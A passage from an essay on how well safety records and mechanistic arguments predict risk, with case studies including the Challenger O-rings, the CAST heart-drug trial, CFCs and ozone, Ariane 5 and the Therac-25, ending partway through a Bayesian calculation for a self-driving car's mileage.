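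In Taiwan, the people with the most experience of the herbs were also at risk. Yang and colleagues describe a study of 6,548 Chinese herbalists whose death rate from urological cancers between 1985 and 2000 was about three times what was expected. They had breathed in and swallowed the powder while grinding and packing it. The excess became apparent only in national death records.

A disease can be known for decades before its cause is found. In the 1950s, doctors described a slow kidney disease in Balkan farming communities along the Danube, and at least 25,000 people have or may have it. Researchers suspected several causes, including a mould toxin, before strong evidence accumulated in the 2000s that the villagers were eating bread made from flour contaminated with *Aristolochia* seeds.

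According to Gao and colleagues, old Chinese texts advised caution with these plants and warned against prolonged use. The Belgian patients took them for more than a year, in a slimming mixture that no tradition had prescribed. Some of the traditional experience was also with other plants, since Chinese suppliers began replacing two traditional herbs with *Aristolochia* species in the 1930s and had done so everywhere by 1950. Defenders of traditional knowledge can cite these facts, but ordinary prescriptions in Taiwan also raised the risk of cancer, and the old texts did not indicate what the danger was. Some legal systems accept long use as evidence that a herbal medicine is safe. *The quest for modernisation of traditional Chinese medicine* calls it only an indication, because medium-term and long-term harms are unlikely to be noticed.

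People who studied the plants directly gave better warnings. *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents* mentions an 1825 report of human poisoning and cases in horses in the 1950s. Romanian researchers described kidney damage from aristolochic acid in 1964, but Cold War divisions kept their findings from becoming known abroad. In 1982, eight years before the slimming pills reached Belgian patients, a German group reported that the acid caused cancer in rats.

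### The shuttle's damaged seals

The harm from aristolochic acid was hidden. NASA, the US space agency, could see signs of trouble before it lost the space shuttle Challenger, but officials found them reassuring.

Pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. After most flights, engineers recovered the boosters and inspected them. On seven of the 23 flights they could check, gas had eroded O-rings in these joints or leaked past them, but none of those flights ended in disaster. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

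The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticized the officials' reasoning in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. If engineers design a bridge to carry its load without cracking, and a beam then cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has "no safety factor at all", even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint and had no grounds for expecting the damage to stop at a third next time. Feynman compared relying on earlier successful flights to playing Russian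 roulette, where surviving one round is little comfort for the next.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and thought special care might bring the rate down to 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success had to be very close to 1, which treated the need for safety as evidence of it.

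Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which was too short a record to settle the disagreement. The chance of such a run was 79 per cent at the engineers' rate and almost 100 per cent at the managers', so it was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. The upper bound on the loss rate from 24 clean flights is about 1 in 8. A single loss was far more informative, because the chance of at least one in 25 flights is 22 per cent at the engineers' rate and 0.025 per cent at the managers'. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

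### The flights that managers left out

Challenger launched at about 31°F (−1°C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in such cold. In the discussion that followed, participants compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings. These temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and one of the warmest flights had two damaged rings. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

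Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, put the 16 flights without damage, all launched at 66°F or warmer, back into the data. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. Looking only at the damaged flights had hidden this pattern, since nobody can tell whether cold makes damage more likely without knowing how many warm flights had none.

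They then fitted a curve in which the log-odds of damage to a ring fall in a straight line as the temperature rises:

log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

The formula gives each ring about a 5 per cent chance of damage at 70°F, about 26 per cent at 53°F, and 82 per cent at 31°F, or damage to about five of the six main rings. Dalal and colleagues then estimated the chances that gas would pass a damaged ring and defeat the backup behind it, and put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting to launch until 60°F would have cut their estimate to about 2 per cent.

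These figures depend on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. Lavine (1991), in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, objected that the flight data cannot settle the curve's shape at untried temperatures. The objection is sound, but it weakens the 82 per cent figure much more than the case against launching. No earlier flight had launched in freezing conditions, so the record could not support confidence either way. Engineers did have a mechanistic reason to expect worse performance, because cold rubber recovers its shape slowly and may not close a gap in time. Feynman demonstrated this at a public hearing by squeezing a piece of O-ring material in a clamp and dipping it in iced water.

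### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A long record cannot include a disaster that killed everyone who might have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that humanity's history understates the risk of catastrophes such as giant asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because people can look back only on a past that allowed them to exist. This is called an observation selection effect.

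Their simplest model has one possible disaster. Let P be the chance that it happened at some point in the past, and Q the chance that humans would exist today if it did. For people who do exist, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the disaster happened = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening (P) and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q), then across many similar planets, about 9 per cent of those that still have observers would have the disaster in their past. Observers who took that frequency for the true one would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. When Q is zero, no observers ever find such a disaster in their past, however common it is.

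A similar problem arose when physicists planned more powerful particle accelerators and some people worried that collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had caused comparable collisions for billions of years without doing so. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, noted that the Earth's survival is weak support, since nobody could have observed its destruction. They instead used the date of the Earth's formation, which this selection effect would not distort. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before disaster struck, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that planets suffer such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years.

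Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that selection biases estimates of risk in this way. On a view like this, people can treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the chance per century of a hazard that kills everyone is either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Humanity would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving twenty centuries in the first case and a 12 per cent chance in the second, so its survival favours the lower risk by a factor of eight. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story supports this reasoning. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to think that they meant to miss.

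Those who believe in the anthropic shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots and could have predicted the outcome, whereas no human observer was waiting to see whether the Earth would survive its first four billion years. In a universe with many planets, some would survive by luck at almost any level of risk, and every observer would live on one of those. Critics answer that people know not only that some planet survived, but that this one did. Philosophers still disagree about whether an observer's existence counts as evidence or as a precondition for having any.

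The argument matters much less for ordinary technologies, whichever side is right. If a steering failure kills a driver, the police still record the crash, so Q is 1, the formula returns P, and the record needs no correction for missing observers.

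## How reliable are arguments from mechanism?

Mechanistic arguments can warn of harms that a safety record has missed. Engineers expected cold rubber to seal badly on Challenger's last flight, and in the 1970s chemists used a mechanistic argument to show that chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed harmless, threatened the ozone layer. But such arguments can also lead people into harm. In the 1980s, doctors relied on one to prescribe heart drugs that turned out to kill patients.

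### The heartbeat drugs

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Extra beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts that large studies had linked a quarter to a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several new drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely.

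Earlier trials had not shown that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats saved lives. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. In June 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a larger trial at 27 centres. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to heart attack survivors with extra beats, and only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main trial. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design gave the argument that suppressing extra beats saves lives its best chance, because everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment.

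In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. The final death counts, after an average of ten months, are below. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
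| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients, mostly from the irregular rhythms they were supposed to prevent. Doctors probably would not have noticed this in ordinary practice. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common with and without the drugs, so patients showed no sign of the added risk. A doctor treating 20 such patients for ten months would have expected one or two deaths with the drugs and about one without them.

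The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

The investigators could not explain the deaths at the time. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation cardiologists now favour. Flecainide slows electrical signals through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can get blocked along one path and return along another, setting off the heart again in a self-sustaining loop. The drug did suppress extra beats, but it also made these loops more likely, which the original argument had left out.

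The philosopher Bennett Holman thinks this history is unfair to mechanistic reasoning. In his account, as Leefmann summarises it, cardiologists disagreed about the mechanism all along. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. But at a conference organised by the US drug regulator and the manufacturers, a chairman with industry funding steered the experts towards accepting fewer extra beats, instead of fewer deaths, as proof that a drug worked. On this account, some of the blame belongs to the institutions that used the reasoning. The account also shows that a plausible mechanism could be accepted in place of evidence about survival even while experts disputed the mechanism.

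### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes deadly. They became the standard propellant in spray cans, and by 1968 annual sales had reached 2.3 billion cans, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. CFCs barely react with anything, which made them safe to handle and gave them an excellent safety record, but also let them stay in the air.

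In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found the chlorofluorocarbon CCl3F in every air sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica. The atmosphere held about as much of it as industry had ever made. In 1973, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, set out to learn what would eventually happen to it.

They started with the processes that remove other gases from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and natural oxidants attack molecules that contain hydrogen. CFCs are transparent, barely soluble and free of hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them. They drift for decades until some reach a height of 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone that shields the air below from ultraviolet light. The reactions there are

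CCl3F + ultraviolet light → CCl2F + Cl

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom (Cl) that destroys an ozone molecule (O3) in the second reaction is regenerated in the third and can destroy another. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, estimated that each chlorine atom destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules, at a time when industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already found the chlorine cycle while studying volcanoes and rocket exhaust. Molina and Rowland showed that CFCs would supply it with chlorine.

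In June 1974, Molina and Rowland published their argument that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Rowland (1987) recalled that it passed almost unnoticed until a press conference that September. Nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. In 1975, two research groups sent up balloons to collect air and found that the amount of CCl3F, a CFC, fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans later that decade.

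Measurements of ozone itself still showed no harm. Three independent analyses of the data for 1970 to 1979, summarised by the United Nations Environment Programme, found changes of +0.8, +1.7 and +1.0 per cent, all within the margin of error. One of them came from DuPont, a maker of CFCs. Forecasts of the eventual loss also kept changing. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated 7.5 per cent in 1976 and later raised this to 16.5 per cent (Jacobs 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). Later academy reports lowered the estimate to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984.

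In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was collapsing each spring. The October average had fallen from 300–320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. The forecasts had missed this because they left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that had kept it harmless, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone through a different and very fast cycle. Molina and Rowland had based their 1974 calculations on reactions between gases, and said that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles.

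Analysts had also missed a loss of ozone in the northern record. Ozone varies much more from year to year in winter than in summer, so Rowland and his colleague Neil Harris re-examined the longest series, from Arosa in Switzerland, one calendar month at a time. They found that several autumn and winter months had significantly less ozone after 1970 than in the previous four decades. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations it examined that had long enough records.

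In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later agreed that the major industrial countries would stop production by 1996. The chemical argument that CFCs would deplete ozone had come eleven years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone loss. The argument was right about the danger, but the forecasts based on it were badly wrong about where and how fast the loss would appear.

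### Howick's conditions

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, asks when doctors should trust an argument like the one for the heartbeat drugs. He defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from a treatment to a result that matters to patients, such as living longer. He rejects both the view that such reasoning is worthless and the view that doctors always need it alongside comparative trials.

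Mechanisms in the body are often only partly known. Every swallowed drug passes through the body's metabolism, yet a standard chart of metabolism comes with 49 notes, some of which state that researchers do not know how a step works.

Several mechanisms may also act at once and in opposite directions. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they treat. Each step in a mechanism also has only some probability of working. If a treatment depends on five independent steps that each work in 90 per cent of patients, all five work in only 59 per cent. In the body the steps are often not independent, so multiplying their probabilities may give the wrong answer.

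People can easily produce a plausible story for a useless treatment. Doctors justified bloodletting with the theory that illness came from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The argument for hormone replacement therapy was much better, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats and reduce clotting, and studies found fewer deaths among women who took hormones than among women who did not. In 2002 a randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among women taking them. The earlier studies had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones could hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

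Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning on two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. The argument must also explicitly account for the mechanisms' complexity and the role of chance.

Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe, and a later trial confirmed that it does. But clinical studies had already covered the uncertain biological steps, so mechanistic reasoning was needed only for the simple mechanical one.

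The argument for the heartbeat drugs meets neither condition. Researchers knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but not that suppressing them prevented deaths, and they did not weigh the drugs' other effects on a damaged heart. The argument about CFCs did better. Molina and Rowland used measured reaction rates and estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years, giving a range because they were unsure how quickly air mixes upwards. By a strict standard, their argument was still incomplete because it left out reactions on cloud particles.

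The missing piece mattered less for CFCs partly because the argument was a warning. Showing that something is dangerous requires finding only one route to harm and checking that nothing blocks it, while showing that it is safe requires ruling out every important route. The cloud reactions left out of the CFC argument made ozone loss worse, so the warning still held, whereas the effect that the cardiologists missed reversed their conclusion.

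Atmospheric scientists could also check whether an unknown process was removing CFCs by comparing the total amount released with the amount still in the air. This comparison measured the combined effect of every removal process, including any that nobody had thought of. In 1995 it gave a lifetime of 50 years for CCl3F, within the 40 to 55 years originally calculated. The equivalent check for the heartbeat drugs, counting deaths in a randomised trial, came after doctors had prescribed them widely.

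Howick's conditions are harder to apply before the outcome is known. A cardiologist in 1985 could have believed that all the important mechanisms had been identified, because a list of known mechanisms does not show which ones are missing.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some safety arguments end in a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. To get the overall chance, an assessor must add the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound:

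P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 10^-9, or one in a billion. An assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk in that case would be 10^-3, or one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.99) + (10^-3 × 0.01) ≈ 10^-5

The overall risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so a smaller stated risk would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, put the chance of it causing a black-hole disaster below 10^-40. Given the same doubts about that argument, the overall risk would still be about one in 100,000.

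A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also examined a safety analysis for an earlier American collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. It did overlook the selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and corrected for only after the collider had been running for five years.

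The formula matters for ordinary engineering too. Before any 787 battery had failed, an assessor who was 99 per cent sure of Boeing's estimate of the venting rate, and assigned a 1 per cent probability to a rate of one venting in 25,000 hours, should have expected about one venting in 2 million hours, five times the rate Boeing estimated.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Many flaws, such as a rounding error or a missing reference, rarely change the conclusion. Even after a fatal flaw, the assessor only goes back to whatever risk seemed reasonable without the argument, and people disagree widely about that risk when nobody has seen the disaster. If the assessor had put this risk at 10^-6 instead of 10^-3, the overall figure would have been about 10^-8, which is still ten times the report's.

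Ord and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. This is true of moderate risks, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The second is that the formula would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

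Assessors can reduce the risk by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 10^-7. The safety case for the Geneva collider uses two such arguments. Several physical theories predict that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. Even if those theories are wrong, cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes inside very dense stars, and those stars have survived far longer than they could have if such black holes were dangerous.

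### What a formal proof covers

Software engineers sometimes go further than calculation and give a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program or design meets a written specification. Computers can check every step, so mistakes in the reasoning become very unlikely. Ord and colleagues' analysis shows why this does not remove the problem. They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts, which are whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model applies that theory adequately to the case (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

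P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Suppose that these probabilities are 99.9, 99.5 and 99.6 per cent, so that the chance of a flaw is about 1 per cent. A perfect proof would raise the last figure to 100 per cent but reduce the chance of a flaw only to about 0.6 per cent, because the mathematics might still not describe the real system.

An argument from mechanism can fail because its model leaves something out, even when the theory is well understood and the arithmetic is correct. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

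Software can fail in the same way. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Engineers could have proved each program correct against a specification that did not mention units. A search routine in the standard Java library worked for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very large lists. It added two positions in the list, and the sum could exceed the largest number its format could hold. A proof that assumed integers have no upper limit would have missed the fault. Even a program with no faults depends on the chip that runs it, and millions of Intel's early Pentium processors made errors in some calculations.

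Proofs about redundant systems, such as steer-by-wire, also depend on how the system is described. An engineer can prove that a car keeps its steering if at least one of two signal paths works. The proof remains valid even if a shared software mistake disables both paths, because it doesn't show that either path will work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the usual reliability calculations are based on how long components last and ignore design faults of this kind.

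Proofs remain useful because they can rule out whole classes of error and leave engineers with fewer assumptions to check. But engineers still have to check those assumptions on the real system, whether it is a car, a reactor or an AI model. GS Yuasa's nail test of the 787 battery left out the ground wire, and a proof about the battery on the bench would not have corrected that omission.

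## Does a safety record carry over when the technology changes?

The industrial cells behind Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery had an accurate record, but it belonged to other cells in other surroundings.

A safety record measures a system's reliability under one combination of design, manufacture, use, maintenance and modification. In *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) treat the reliability of a real system as the joint result of these factors, and they cite the standard definition of reliability as a system's ability to do its job "under stated conditions for a stated period of time". Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers cannot predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other, because they do not know how to measure the demands that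 a site makes on software.

A bridge beam that holds twice its working load will almost certainly hold the working load, because a lighter load strains it less in every way that matters. By contrast, software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than because some quantity is too large, so a program that has survived years of heavy use may still fail under light use.

### Similarity is a claim about mechanism

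People who apply an old system's safety record to a new one assume that the two are similar enough. Any two systems are alike in some respects and different in others, so this assumption means little until someone specifies which respects matter. Which ones matter depends on how the systems work and how they fail.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, makes the general point with two inferences about melting points. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is reliable, because samples of an element nearly always share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

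Norton concludes that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. A good induction is justified by facts about its own subject, which he sums up in the slogan "All induction is local". Nobody can say how reliable it is in general to infer from some cases to all, but people can assess the risk of a particular induction by investigating the facts it depends on, such as whether samples of an element are uniform or whether a new battery cell vents under the same conditions as an old one.

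One objection is that people must have learned the licensing fact by induction too, so it needs its own licence. Norton accepts the regress but denies that it is harmful. He replies that scientists always support facts with other facts, and that nobody has shown that these chains go on for ever. He leaves open exactly how they end.

Software engineers have fewer such facts, which is why the lack of an agreed measure of similarity troubled Littlewood and Strigini. Chemists were once in much the same position. Norton observes that before modern chemistry emerged in the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample.

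In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asked how researchers can apply results from one population to another. He described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that a drug's effects in mice are a good guide to its effects in people, a researcher seems to need to know how the drug acts in people, which would make the mouse study unnecessary. Engineers can face the same problem when they turn to an old technology's safety record because they do not yet know how the new one fails. According to Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

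Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, calls this comparative process tracing. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats at doses that barely affect mice. In rats, mice and people, the liver first turns the poison into a reactive form that can damage DNA. Mice then neutralise nearly all of it, but rats do not, and human livers resemble rat livers at this stage. A researcher can learn this from liver tissue, without waiting for people to develop cancer, and so choose the rat as the better model for humans.

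The method avoids the circle because it requires less knowledge of the new system than a full explanation would. But someone has to know the stages and guess correctly where the differences are.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 30 seconds, then swung off course and broke up, and its self-destruct system blew it apart. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on every flight of the older Ariane 4.

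The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as Ariane 4's.

One routine in the unit aligned its instruments before launch and had no purpose afterwards. Engineers on earlier Ariane rockets let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The Board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

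The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Engineers had checked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

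They were right about the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, because the rocket could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number overflowed, first in the standby unit and about a twentieth of a second later in the active one. Each unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

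Ariane 4's flights had not effectively tested for this failure, so a hundred more successful ones would have added no evidence about it. The second unit gave no protection either, because it ran the same software and met the same velocity. Standby units protect well against parts that break at random, and the Board found that the Ariane programme had mainly considered such faults.

A stage-by-stage comparison would probably have exposed the problem, because the trajectory was one of the most obvious differences between the two rockets and directly affected the calculation. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers also replaced the real units with software models in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units fully qualified already. Trust in the units' earlier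 qualification and service thus helped remove tests that would have shown their limits. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

### The Therac-25

Ariane 5 ran old software in new conditions, while the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, reused software from earlier machines that had more safeguards. The Therac-25 is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong.

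Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were versions of older machines that hospitals had used without computers. The computer only made the controls more convenient, and the machines kept their hardware interlocks, physical or electrical devices that stop the beam when something is in the wrong position. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left many of these checks to software. Its programmers started from the Therac-6 code and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

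The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter evened out and greatly weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in another position.

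On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set several magnets, and the program checked for corrections only while it set the first. A correction made later in those eight seconds moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at its X-ray settings. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Another patient at Tyler was overdosed in the same way on 11 April and died within three weeks.

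The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated the Therac-20 that the centre used for teaching. Ever since the centre had acquired it, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped when a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem had stopped for months. Borger found that beginners triggered the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways. Each time, a protective circuit kept the beam off.

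As far as anyone knew, the Therac-20's software had never hurt a patient, but the software was faulty, and the machine was safe because sound hardware interlocks caught the errors. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without those interlocks. The Therac-20's blown fuses were a record of how often the software had failed and the hardware had caught it. Counting and investigating them would have given a warning before the Therac-25 treated its first patient. AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that the new machine used Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

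AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing, including use in the field, had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without giving a reason. The Therac-25's early record was then reassuring. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident. But by the 3/n rule, 500 treatments without an overdose show only that the risk is probably below about 1 in 170.

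AECL also misjudged its own repair. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, it suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch system and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A few months later, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns. Partly because of AECL's claim, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could be responsible. AECL agreed and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

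Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25's coding error as unusual, since most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some condition, as later happened with Ariane 5. They also think it is a mistake to focus on fixing individual errors, because almost any complex program will sometimes behave unexpectedly. When AECL recalled the machine in 1987, its changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

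### How much is "no worse than before" worth?

Most changes are smaller than these, and engineers often have good reasons to think a new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much of the old record still counts when engineers have such reasons. The calculation is the same whether a car is updated or moves to a new city.

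The assessor who was 90 per cent sure that a car met its design goal needed 69 million fatality-free miles for 95 per cent confidence. In this example, the old version of the car, A, has driven those miles. The assessor also states the probability that the new version, B, has a death rate no higher than A's, which is called the no-worse-than belief.

If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent, Zhao and colleagues put the figure at around 170 million, far more than A originally needed.

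Their proof shows why. With a second version to consider, the least favourable prior contains three possibilities instead of two. In the formulas, θ is the belief that A meets the goal and φ the no-worse-than belief. The goal is ε, the human death rate is p, and the clean mileages are nA and nB. After the driving, the weights of the three possibilities are

both versions just meet the goal: (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(nA + nB))

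both are slightly worse than human drivers: (1 − θ) × e^(−p(nA + nB))

A is almost perfect and B is slightly worse than human drivers: (1 − φ) × e^(−p × nB)

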